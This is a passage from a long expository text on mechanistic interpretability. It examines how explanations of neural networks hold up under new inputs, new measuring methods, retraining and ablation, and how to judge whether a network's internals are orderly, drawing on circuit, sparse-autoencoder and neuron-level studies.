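An explanation that is accurate and cites the right grounds may still hold only for the sentences, measuring method and network used to find it. To test its robustness, researchers change one of these at a time, or damage the network and observe the effect. A failure can count against the explanation, the model or sometimes neither.

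| What changes | What a failure usually means | What it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The explanation, or the model's own mechanism, covers fewer cases than people thought. | The explanation, if the model still answers correctly. The model, if its answers fail too. |
| Measuring method | The result depends on what the method leaves in place. | The explanation, unless its claim specifies the method. |
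| Training run | A retrained tool describes the same network differently, or a retrained network works differently. | The claim that the explanation is the only one, or that it is general. |
| Damage | Other parts compensate for the missing one. | The inference that the missing part was unimportant. |

### New inputs

Researchers often try to find out what a neuron does by collecting the inputs that activate it most and looking for what they share. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, did this with BERT, an early language model from Google. Among questions from Quora, neuron 221 responded most to those about the meanings of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, it responded most to sentences that open with a date, and among sentences from novels, it responded most to characters taking things out of a pocket or briefcase. Someone who looked at only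 one of these datasets would have given the neuron a confident label. The neurons in the study showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets.

The annotators found a pattern in 80% of the top-ten lists for neurons, 82% of the lists for random directions, and 14% of the random sets of sentences. Random directions probably produce patterns mainly because sentences from one dataset occupy their own region of the activation space, where neighbouring sentences tend to resemble each other. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be neighbours and to share a topic. That topic may reflect that part of the dataset more than the neuron.

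A better test uses the whole range of activations and checks whether some word becomes steadily more or less common as the activation rises. This happened for 27% of neuron-word pairs in the novels and 23% in the Wikipedia passages, but for only 7% in both. A pattern that appears in only one dataset counts against the neuron's label, because the neuron did not change between datasets. Probes can fail in the same way. For example, some truth probes did no better than guessing on sentences with "not".

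*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* describes a larger test of circuits, in which researchers wrote several variants of each of four tasks. In one task, the prompt lists which object is in which box and ends with a question about what a certain box contains. A circuit found in Qwen2.5-7B using questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on such questions, but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The team compared 136 pairs of variants. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86, only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 neither did. The team used only tasks that the models perform reasonably well, so these failures are mainly evidence against the circuits as explanations of a whole task.

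Testing on varied inputs from the start doesn't solve the problem. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit for arithmetic had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the box task, and a circuit for the box task had 0.12 on arithmetic. A circuit found on an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on boxes. Nearly all its connections came from one or both of the separate circuits, so it apparently combined two mechanisms. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) concludes that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable, because paraphrasing a prompt can change the circuit and there is no limit to the ways of phrasing a task.

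Two circuits can look different and still do the same thing. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, studied a copying task in which a model reads a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" and must continue with "D". They varied only how common the words were in the model's training data, and extracted 75 circuits from five models. Circuits for rare words had more connections than circuits for common ones, which suggested that the models process rare words differently. But the connections that seemed specific to one group of words also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most groups shared were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches with equally common words also produced different circuits. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small networks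 to follow two rules that used different components, and the tests distinguished between them.

A circuit's failure on the other inputs, rather than a difference in its parts, is therefore the best evidence for separate mechanisms. In the study of task variants, the median overlap was 54% for circuits that worked in both directions and 55% for circuits that worked in only one, so overlap would not have distinguished the two groups.

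In all these cases the model kept giving right answers while the explanation failed. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) reports the opposite case. The researchers located the circuit that models use for sums written in digits and measured whether the models also used it when the same sums were written in words. When a model did not use the circuit, it almost always got the answer wrong, though using it did not guarantee a right answer. The explanation passes the test because it helps predict where the model's ability runs out. The wrong answers show a limit of the model, whose grasp of addition depends partly on the notation.

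### A new measuring method

The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 recovered 87% of the full model's score when its discoverers tested it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the measurement with small changes. They varied whether they ablated whole components or single connections between them, whether they inserted averages or activations from another sentence, and whether they did so at every word or only at the positions the circuit leaves out. Some versions gave scores below 0%. Others gave scores above 100%, meaning the circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did. The version closest to the original hypothesis, which ablated single connections at specific positions, had a median well over 100%.

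The score also depends on whether researchers average the logit differences before computing a percentage, or compute a percentage for each sentence and then average. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit recovers 100% by the first method. The second method gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. It also gave substantially higher scores on the real circuit, where the middle half of the scores for single sentences spanned up to 50 percentage points.

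Some of this variation arises because different ablations test different claims. Replacing activations with zeros, unlike replacing them with averages, removes the information that all the sentences share, including the fact that a name should come next. A circuit that passes a test with zeros must therefore include whatever makes the model produce a name.

Miller and colleagues showed that the ablation method can change which connections count as part of a circuit. They used tiny transformers compiled from a known program, so the correct explanation is known. One of these transformers calculates what share of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Replacing the connection's activation with one from another input preserves this information, while replacing it with zeros destroys it, so the connection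 belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under swapping. Three automatic search methods had seemed to fail on this network because researchers had judged them against the zero-ablation circuit. When Miller and colleagues compared them with the circuit defined by swapping, all three recovered it perfectly.

A changed score thus counts against the explanation only if the new method still tests what the explanation claims. Sometimes the right method is clear, as when an explanation claims that a circuit consists of particular connections, which requires a test that keeps only those connections. Makou and colleagues compared this test with a looser one that also keeps every other outgoing connection of the components involved. The looser test raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

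If no single method is clearly right, it seems sensible to use several and put more trust in what they agree on. The biologist Richard Levins called truth "the intersection of independent lies", because methods with different weaknesses are unlikely to produce the same error. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, accept that trustworthy explanations need such agreement but argue that it isn't enough, since all the methods may be wrong together. For example, the name-mover heads in GPT-2 could seem unimportant whether researchers ablate them with zeros, averages or swapped activations, because backup heads might compensate every time.

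Schuster and Boge therefore require each method to be robust by itself before anyone compares it with others. It should give similar explanations for similar cases and different explanations for different ones. If *X*(*z*) is the explanation that a method gives for case *z*, *d*′ is the distance between cases and *d* the distance between explanations, the two conditions are

*d*′(*z*₁, *z*₂) < ε ⇒ *d*(*X*(*z*₁), *X*(*z*₂)) < δ

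*d*′(*z*₁, *z*₂) > ε′ ⇒ *d*(*X*(*z*₁), *X*(*z*₂)) > δ′

The thresholds depend on the context, and a weaker version of the second condition allows occasional exceptions, because two different cases sometimes have the same explanation. Saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered to an image classifier, often violate the second condition because they look very similar whether the network is trained or has random weights. The autoencoder features that scored well on random transformers fail in the same way.

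Schuster and Boge's argument is purely conceptual, and they leave open how often methods that meet their conditions give correct explanations. Compiled transformers would be a good way to test this.

### A new training run

A sparse autoencoder starts from random weights, so researchers can retrain it with a different random seed and see which features reappear. Because the network under study doesn't change between runs, a feature's failure to reappear is a reason to doubt that it is one of the network's own units.

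Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired the features of two autoencoders to make the pairs as similar as possible overall. They counted a feature as shared if it pointed in nearly the same direction as its partner (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). Only 30% of about 131,000 features were shared for one layer of Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% of about 33,000 for a layer of the much smaller Pythia-160M. Across nine runs on the smaller model, about 35% of the features in a typical autoencoder appeared in no other run.

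Some of the features that don't recur are still interpretable. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. Any single run therefore probably misses some interpretable features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder provides a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of the features the network really uses.

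In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This figure can't be compared directly with the earlier ones because the models and dictionary sizes differ. Many features reappeared nearly every time, a smaller group almost never did, and few were in between. Removing some of the stable features harmed the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, which mostly responded to superficial things such as punctuation or fragments of words.

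However, the unstable features together covered much the same subspace in each run, just as two sets of axes can describe the same plane without sharing an axis. A claim about the subspace can therefore hold across runs even if a claim about one of its features does not. For the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the obvious test would be to retrain the autoencoder several times and count how often a feature for the bridge appears.

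### Many explanations of one small network

Competing explanations can also arise without autoencoders. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data can single out one set of values for its parameters. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests of mechanistic interpretability can likewise single out one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit.

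One study found 85 circuits that each gave every right answer on their own. It then interpreted the neurons in each circuit as logic gates and accepted any interpretation that fitted the activations. This produced 45,543 interpretations, an average of about 536 per circuit.

A single neuron can have several interpretations because someone has to decide which activations count as "true". Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are false, 0.5 when one is true and 1 when both are. The neuron computes OR if activations above 0.25 count as true, and AND if only those above 0.75 do. Each choice affects how later neurons can be interpreted, so the number of possible interpretations multiplies.

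Starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network gave a similar result. XOR can be written as "at least one but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". A network of this depth could implement 56 such formulas. Méloux and colleagues tested two of them with interchange interventions and found 159 mappings onto the network with perfect scores, including at least one for each formula.

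As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number, but the decline levelled off at about four gates. The team also could not settle on one explanation by choosing the simplest.

These counts exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, since circuits that differ by one dispensable connection are counted separately. Makou and colleagues showed that such differences may not matter to the computation. But "this neuron computes OR" and "this neuron computes AND" are different claims about the same neuron, and the tests could not distinguish between them. It is unknown whether the problem is as bad in language models. Méloux and colleagues admit that their networks are toys, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear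 at larger scales should show why.

### Whether two networks share an explanation

Researchers can also retrain the network or study a different one. If the second network does the task differently, the explanation of the first can still be true, but it is less general than it might have seemed. Comparing two networks is difficult when each may have thousands of explanations.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to test whether two networks work in the same way without stating an explanation of either. Researchers first make variants of each network by altering components that have no effect on the task, so each variant should have the same explanation as the original. They then check whether a network's activations resemble those of its own variant more than those of the other network, judging resemblance by how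 well a linear map converts one set of activations into the other. If the two networks work in the same way, the variant should be closer only about half the time.

The score, called congruity, is

1 − |*s*/*n* − 1|

where *n* is the number of trials and *s* is how often a network was closer to its own variant, with two comparisons per trial. Suppose there are ten trials and therefore 20 comparisons. If the variant is closer in ten of them, congruity is 1. If it is closer in 17, congruity is 1 − |1.7 − 1| = 0.3.

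To calibrate the test, Sun and Toneva wrote six programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the programs sort the list and two count the numbers. They built 100 transformers for each program. Congruity was high between transformers with the same program, averaged 0.43 between those with different sorting programs, and averaged 0.01 between sorters and counters. The score therefore also distinguishes similar algorithms from very different ones.

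When the test was applied to the indirect-object task, average congruity was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family and 0.92 within the Pythia family, but only 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies, which had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and another in Pythia models of all sizes. An explanation of a small Pythia model may therefore apply to a much larger one, but the GPT-2 circuit should not be expected to apply to Pythia models.

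To create variants, researchers use a circuit someone has already found to identify which components are irrelevant. If that circuit is only one of many, or omits backup components, some variants may not have the same explanation as the original. Méloux's results make this weakness more serious.

### Damage to the network

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found compensation like that of GPT-2's backup heads in a larger language model, with 7 billion parameters. The researchers measured how strongly each layer pushes directly towards the model's answer, and how much the answer weakens when they replace the layer's output. For most prompts and layers, the answer weakened by less than the layer's direct contribution, even though replacing the output should also disrupt any later layers that use it. In the paper's examples, a later attention layer contributed more after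 the replacement, and MLP layers that normally push against the answer did so less.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured how much the rest of a model compensates when a single attention head is removed. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token, but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up about 0.3. The compensation was usually partial, and for the same head it could range from almost nothing to more than the head's original contribution.

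Some of the compensation for a removed head comes from rescaling rather than from backup components. Before producing an output, the model rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Removing a head tends to shrink the stream, so the rescaling amplifies what is left. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of the compensation to this.

When one part of a network can take over for another, testing them one at a time can make both look unimportant. Suppose removing a main head lowers a model's score by 0.1, removing its backup has no effect, and removing both lowers the score by 2. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that measurements of single parts in the undamaged model cannot always distinguish an idle backup from an irrelevant part. They propose measuring each candidate's effect twice, with the main part present and with it removed, and ranking the candidates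 by how much the effect grows. In the example, the backup's effect grows from 0 to 1.9, while an irrelevant head's effect stays at 0.

GPT-2's three main name-mover heads have eight known backups. The new method ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the undamaged model. When the team instead removed three other heads, which caused similar damage, the figure was about 40%, so the method had found backups specific to the name-mover heads. The method requires researchers to know the main part already. A head's direct effect can help them identify it, since a later backup does not reduce what the head itself contributes.

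Gong and colleagues describe the backups as dormant until the damage occurs. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, think that many apparent backups are active all along, as counterweights. They had four models judge statements as true or false, found the one or two neurons in each that carried about half of the verdict, and weakened their signal in steps. At a signal strength λ of 1 these neurons are untouched, at 0 they no longer distinguish true from false, and at −1 they behave as if the statement were the opposite one. The contribution of a later part to the right verdict usually followed a straight line:

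*E*(λ) = *own* + γλ

Suppose *own* is 1 and γ is −3. In the undamaged model, the part contributes 1 − 3 = −2, which counts against the verdict. When the signal is gone, it contributes 1. The part responds in the same way throughout, but someone who compares only these two states might think it has switched on to support the verdict. A real switch's contribution would stay flat up to some threshold and then jump.

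Of 81 later neurons and directions, 68 had a slope that clearly differed from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the contributions at strengths in between fairly well. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed such a line, and all seven were counterweights. The evidence covers only signal strengths between −1 and 1, and a different smooth curve might fit as well.

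The disagreement affects what an explanation has to include. An explanation of the undamaged model can leave out a dormant backup and still be accurate, but it is incomplete if it leaves out a backup that acts as a counterweight.

Compensation usually counts in favour of the model's own understanding, because its answers survive damage, but this depends on what takes over. The backup heads in GPT-2 copy the right name much as the main ones do. If Claude 3.5 Haiku lost the route through Texas and still answered "Austin" only because it associates Dallas with Austin, it would be giving the right answer for a worse reason.

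### When several explanations fit equally well

If two explanations of a network both pass every test, one response is that nobody understands the network yet. If a neuron computes OR under one explanation and AND under the other, a person who can't choose between them doesn't know what the neuron does. Those who take this view want stricter tests. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation might have to account for all the network's internal states and give a causal reason for each part it leaves out. They also mention a broader approach, in which an explanation must pass many different kinds of test rather than excel at one.

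The other response is that each explanation is adequate for some purpose. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen holds that an explanation answers a question asked in a particular context, so no explanation is best for every context. Schuster and Boge defend a similar pluralism. One can explain a rainbow by deducing it from the laws of optics, or by tracing what happens to sunlight as it passes through raindrops. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues argued similarly in their reply to Makelov's team, saying that a method that may activate a dormant route still lets people predict and manipulate the model.

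The pluralist is clearly right about many cases, because explanations at different levels, like those of the rainbow, don't compete. The XOR explanations are harder to reconcile, since Méloux and colleagues held the purpose and the level of description fixed. Even so, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions, and few people would say that physicists therefore fail to understand how a pendulum moves.

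Woodward's what-if questions help to tell when this comparison is fair. If two explanations lead to the same answer to every such question, including questions about new inputs and damage, a person who grasps either one can do what understanding requires. If they lead to different answers, an experiment can in principle decide between them, and people should not rely on either answer until someone runs it. Perfect scores on interchange interventions don't show whether the answers always match, because these interventions test each algorithm only with the swaps it defines. Someone who wants to steer a model on familiar prompts can use either explanation, but someone who has to vouch for the model on unfamiliar prompts first needs to know whether both explanations lead to the same answers there.

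## How to judge whether the internals are orderly

When several explanations of a network pass the same tests, people tend to prefer the simplest, as astronomers came to prefer ellipses around the Sun to epicycles around the Earth. Simplicity could not single out one explanation of the XOR network, but orderliness matters even when there is only one explanation, because a person could correctly memorise what each of ten thousand neurons does and still have no idea what to expect of the next one.

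### Measures of order

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define several measures of how orderly an explanation is. The crudest is parsimony, the number of entities the explanation mentions, where lower is better. The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 has 26 attention heads, so it scores 26. Parsimony ignores how complicated each entity is, and people may disagree about what counts as an entity.

Description length avoids this by counting the bits needed to write the explanation down. To compare explanations that differ in accuracy, one can add the bits needed to correct their errors:

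total length = *L*(*M*) + *L*(*D* | *M*)

Here *L*(*M*) is the length of the explanation or model *M*, and *L*(*D* | *M*) is the length of the data *D* for someone who already has *M*. Suppose a table like LOOK-UP's stores 1,000 distances at 10 bits each, or 10,000 bits in total. EQUATION's formula might take 200 bits, plus 3 bits per distance to correct for air friction, or 3,200 in total. With only 20 distances, the table would take 200 bits and the formula with its corrections would take 260, so a general rule gives a shorter description only if it covers enough cases.

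Parsimony and description length give different results for sparse autoencoders. Training rewards an autoencoder for using few features at once, which is a form of parsimony. But it takes about 10 bits to pick one feature out of a dictionary of a thousand and about 20 bits to pick one out of a million, while the number of features used is one in both cases. In the extreme case, a dictionary could have a separate feature for every input, which would make it a lookup table. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that judging autoencoders by description length gives researchers a principled way to choose the dictionary's size.

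Neither measure shows whether an explanation connects the things it explains. Co-explanation does, by comparing the probability that an explanation *E* gives to the observations together with the product of the probabilities it gives to each one:

co-explanation = log₂ ( *P*(*x*₁, *x*₂ | *E*) / [*P*(*x*₁ | *E*) × *P*(*x*₂ | *E*)] )

Suppose an explanation gives a probability of 0.5 that ablating one attention head will lower a model's score, and the same for a second head. If the heads are unrelated in the explanation, the probability that both ablations lower the score is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and co-explanation is zero. If they are two halves of one step, so that either both matter or neither does, the joint probability is 0.5. If both ablations then lower the score, co-explanation is log₂(0.5/0.25) = 1 bit.

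The measure can't distinguish between explanations that give every observation a probability of 1, because they all score zero (log₂(1/1) = 0). Newton's laws and a complete table of planetary positions would both score zero on any observations they predict with certainty, and we could tell them apart only by length.

Unification is the average co-explanation over the observations researchers would expect if the explanation were true, so in principle they can calculate it before running an experiment. A high unification score does not make an explanation good. Conspiracy theories, for example, connect many facts through hidden common causes, but they usually fail because they need so many extra assumptions.

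The last measure comes from the physicist David Deutsch, who holds that good explanations are hard to vary. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's version, an explanation is hard to vary if no small edit to it increases

log(accuracy) − complexity

where accuracy is the probability it gives to the data. In a Greek myth, winter comes when Persephone visits Hades and her mother Demeter grieves. A storyteller could replace the gods or their motives and still predict one winter a year. The tilt of the Earth's axis also explains winter, but nobody can alter the tilt without changing the prediction, and it explains why Australia has winter while Greece has summer. An account of a circuit is easy to vary in the same way as the myth if researchers could swap the jobs of several heads without changing any prediction.

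Ayonrinde and Jaburi used these and other measures to rate four methods. Clustering sorts inputs or activations into groups and represents each group by a typical member. Researchers can simplify it by using fewer groups, but it doesn't trace causes and is usually inaccurate for a complex model. Sparse autoencoders get some credit for co-explanation because one dictionary must represent every activation in a layer. Their results may be too easy to vary, because some features hardly affect the network's output and researchers often enlarge the dictionary without a clear reason.

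Circuit analysis does well on accuracy and causes but poorly on unification and co-explanation, because researchers mostly explain one task at a time and give no extra credit to circuits that share parts. Induction heads, which continue a sequence that has occurred before, are an exception, since models reuse them for many tasks. Compact proofs do best, because preferring shorter proofs favors simplicity and preferring tighter guarantees favors accuracy.

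These ratings are judgements about what each method encourages, and a particular circuit could do much better than circuits in general. But the criticism of the field is fair. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare counting and naming a model's features to naming every species of beetle in an ecosystem without learning how the beetles evolved or interact.

### Disorder in the description

A long, disjointed explanation doesn't prove that the network is disorderly, because researchers may have described it in the wrong terms. Freeborn gives the example of the Othello model. The first researchers to study it needed non-linear probes to read accurately whether each square was black, white or empty, which suggested that the model stored the board in a complicated way. Neel Nanda later found that the model represents discs as "mine" or "theirs" from the point of view of the player about to move. Linear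 probes, which are much simpler, could read the board accurately in those terms.

Sparse autoencoders can themselves create disorder. When Templeton and colleagues compared their three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, a single feature for San Francisco in the smallest one corresponded to two features in the next and eleven in the largest. Researchers call this feature splitting. Splitting is harmless if the narrow features are subtypes of the broad one, as spaniels are of dogs, but it leaves open how many San Francisco features the network itself has. Patrick Leask and colleagues (2025) showed that the narrow features can be broken down further. They trained a second autoencoder on the directions found by the first, and it broke a feature for Einstein into features for scientists, Germany and famous people.

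Absorption is a more serious problem. In *A is for Absorption*, David Chanin and colleagues (2024) looked for features that respond to words starting with a given letter. A feature for S would respond to most words starting with S but fail on a few, such as "short", for no obvious reason. This happens because the autoencoder is rewarded for using few features. Since "short" always starts with S, an autoencoder with a feature for "short" can add the first-letter information to that feature and leave the S feature off. It then reconstructs the activation just as well with one active feature instead of two. As a result, the label "starts with S" has exceptions that can't be predicted from the label, even if the network itself treats "short" like every other word starting with S.

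Barez and colleagues list splitting and absorption among the known failure modes of sparse autoencoders. Both make the explanation less orderly, but they aren't evidence that the network itself is disorderly.

### The dispute over mixed neurons

Researchers took up sparse autoencoders because they believed the neurons were disorderly. The best-known evidence came from InceptionV1, an early image network, in which one neuron responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer seemed to have a clear meaning. Superposition seemed to explain both findings. If it does, the properties that share a neuron need not have anything in common, and studying neurons one by one is nearly hopeless.

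Nick Cammarata, who helped pioneer the study of single neurons at OpenAI, came to reject this view, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that researchers had misread the evidence. The neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape that both contain, according to a summary of the essay's press coverage in *Media Monitor* (2026). Cammarata blames the confusing last layer of InceptionV1 on flaws in the network's architecture, made worse by weak tools for examining it. Later improvements to the architecture, with the same number of neurons and the same training data, made 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

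Cammarata makes a similar claim about language models. In many current models, a neuron's activation can be negative as well as positive. Cammarata treats each sign as a separate half-neuron and estimates that about 90% of these half-neurons have one main job. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from the same company, Goodfire, describes neurons as sparse, concisely describable and predictable.

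*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic in November, provides independent support. Shone and Dunlap looked at what a neuron contributes to the output, whereas earlier researchers had mostly asked which inputs activate it. A neuron always adds the same vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation and reversed if the activation is negative, so its contribution can have a stable meaning even when its inputs look unrelated. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both for a question about a password-cracking program (John the Ripper) and for one about the author of a Gospel (Saint John).

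In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact.

The "John" neuron also shows that a count of mixed neurons leaves out a lot. It has one job, but its two inputs are related only by a name. If a network were made entirely of such neurons, we could understand each one, like the entries in a dictionary, but the network would have no general principles. Orderliness also depends on how many parts a task needs and how they fit together.

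Tigges and colleagues kept only the most active neurons in each layer of one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and set the others to zero. With 320 of the 4,096 available neurons (7.8%), the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. An online reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), measured the number of parts by counting how many neurons each of 23 open models needed to stay within the same 2.9% limit. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest has so many more neurons that it still needed about twenty times as many for each token.

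Even at 320 neurons per layer, an explanation of one token in a model with 40 such layers would have to cover up to 12,800 neurons, each with an accurate label. *Media Monitor* reports related criticism from two others. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of leading models' workings. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis. If it holds up, researchers could study networks more accurately, because they would not need a second network that introduces its own errors. They would still have to find the principles that connect thousands of legible parts.

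### Many narrow rules for arithmetic

Some of the disorder seems to be in the networks themselves. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues (2025) studied how four language models, including Llama3-8B, add, subtract, multiply and divide numbers short enough to be single tokens. They measured how much each neuron affected the answer and found that roughly 1.5% of the neurons in a layer were enough to preserve most of the models' performance. They then recorded which problems activated each important neuron.

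About nine in ten of these neurons followed a simple pattern. When the model reads "226 − 68 =", for example, one neuron is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it makes every number in that range more likely. Other neurons respond to an operand in a certain range, or to a result with a certain remainder or final digit. No single neuron determines the answer, but several together can. There are 31 numbers from 150 to 180, only 158, 168 and 178 of them end in 8, and only 158 of those three is also between 140 and 160. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

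To test the idea, the researchers removed the neurons whose patterns matched a particular problem. This harmed the model's answer much more than removing the same number of other important neurons. The model therefore uses these heuristics to produce its answer, and each is a relevant ground for that answer, as the last digits were when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59.

The models need more rules than the method children learn. That method uses a table of 100 single-digit sums and a rule for carrying, and it works for numbers of any length. A model's rule for results between 150 and 180 doesn't help with results between 1,150 and 1,180, so the model needs more rules for each new range. Freeborn concludes that such a model partly understands arithmetic, because the patterns it uses are real but don't fully generalise. This evidence concerns answers the model gives in one step. A model that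 writes out its working can break a long sum into short ones, so it needs fewer rules for large numbers.

The researchers' explanation is more orderly than the mechanism it describes. Listing the model's rules would take pages, but "The model combines many rules about ranges and remainders" is a short and unifying statement. It also leads people to expect certain errors, such as an answer with the right last digit but the wrong size.

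### The same picture with different insides

Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley compared orderly and disorderly internals directly in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), using small networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns the pixel's colour, so running it on every pixel produces the whole image.

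Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors picked the images they found interesting and the site made new variants of the networks that generated them. Over many rounds of selection, visitors arrived at recognisable pictures, including a skull, a butterfly and an apple. Kumar and colleagues then used conventional training, which gradually reduces a network's errors, to get networks with the same layout to reproduce these pictures almost perfectly.

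Because each network draws only one picture, researchers can display what every neuron computes as a picture. In the skull network from Picbreeder, many of these pictures were symmetrical and corresponded to parts of a face. Changing one weight made the skull open and close its mouth, and changing another made it wink. In the conventionally trained network, the neurons' pictures showed irregular patches, and changing a single weight distorted the skull in several places at once. The network had no unified representation of the mouth to adjust. Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured entangled representation, meaning that the network splits one thing into disconnected pieces and mixes them with pieces of other things.

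Both networks give practically the same output for every possible input, so no test of the finished pictures could have told them apart. The difference matters when someone wants to adapt the network or when it has to learn something new. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models have the same problem, but their experiment can't confirm it. The networks are tiny, each learned a single image, and the two kinds differ both in who chose the goal and in how the weights changed. The experiment does show that a network can perform perfectly and still be disorderly inside, even when an orderly solution exists.

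### The Fractured Understanding Hypothesis

Freeborn generalises from results like these in the Fractured Understanding Hypothesis, which holds that a deep learning system's understanding tends to consist of many locally reliable pieces. The network's internal variables usually don't match the natural variables of the subject, or mix several of them together. The network may rely on clues that happened to work in the training data. A small change to an input can also push it from one piece to another, so that it suddenly behaves differently although nothing important has changed.

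In one example, Freeborn imagines giving a neural network to the court of Emperor Rudolf II, where Kepler worked on the orbit of Mars. Freeborn trained two versions on observations by Tycho Brahe, including 12 dates on which Mars stood opposite the Sun. The first version predicts the planet's position in the sky directly from the date, by fitting one curve for longitude and another for latitude. It learns some real regularities, such as the loops in which Mars appears to move backwards, but nothing in it corresponds to an orbit.

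In the second version, training can adjust only a few numbers that define an ellipse around the Sun, and fixed rules convert the planet's place on that ellipse into a position in the sky. Training produced an eccentricity of 0.096 and a period of 687.05 days, compared with modern values of about 0.093 and 687 days. The apparent loops now follow from the motion of two planets, without a separate curve to describe them.

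The second version is more orderly mainly because Freeborn built Kepler's ideas into it, as Freeborn acknowledges. The example shows that the variables a network has to work with can determine whether it learns a general rule or a patchwork, but not that a network would find the ellipse on its own.

Freeborn gives three reasons to expect patchworks unless something prevents them. Networks can fit the same data in many ways, most of them untidy. Training improves a network in small steps, so it tends to reach a collection of locally useful rules before a general one. Once the errors are small, training puts little pressure on the network to reorganise what already works. On this view, order requires some extra pressure, such as a penalty on large weights, which can push a small network from memorised sums to a general rule.

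The hypothesis is hard to refute as stated, because a claim that fractured understanding is common allows for exceptions. Freeborn's four worked examples all use small networks with well-defined subjects, and in three of them the network itself acquires a fairly unified grasp of the property in question. The work on arithmetic is the best support for the hypothesis in large language models. The findings about single neurons don't contradict it, since a patchwork can be made of pieces that are each easy to read.

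### Networks trained with few connections

If a network's internals become orderly only under pressure, researchers can try to apply that pressure during training. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), training small language models on Python code while forcing nearly all the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron could therefore read from and write to only a few places, which left little room for tangled connections.

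The team wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens. For each task, they removed as many parts of the model as they could while keeping its performance at a fixed level, replacing each removed part with its average activation. The remaining circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with the same overall prediction error.

In one task the model must close a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit uses two neurons and one attention head. One neuron detects quotation marks of either kind, and the other distinguishes double from single. At the end of the text, the attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the mark's type from the second. A person can hold this explanation in mind, and removing any part of the circuit breaks the behaviour.

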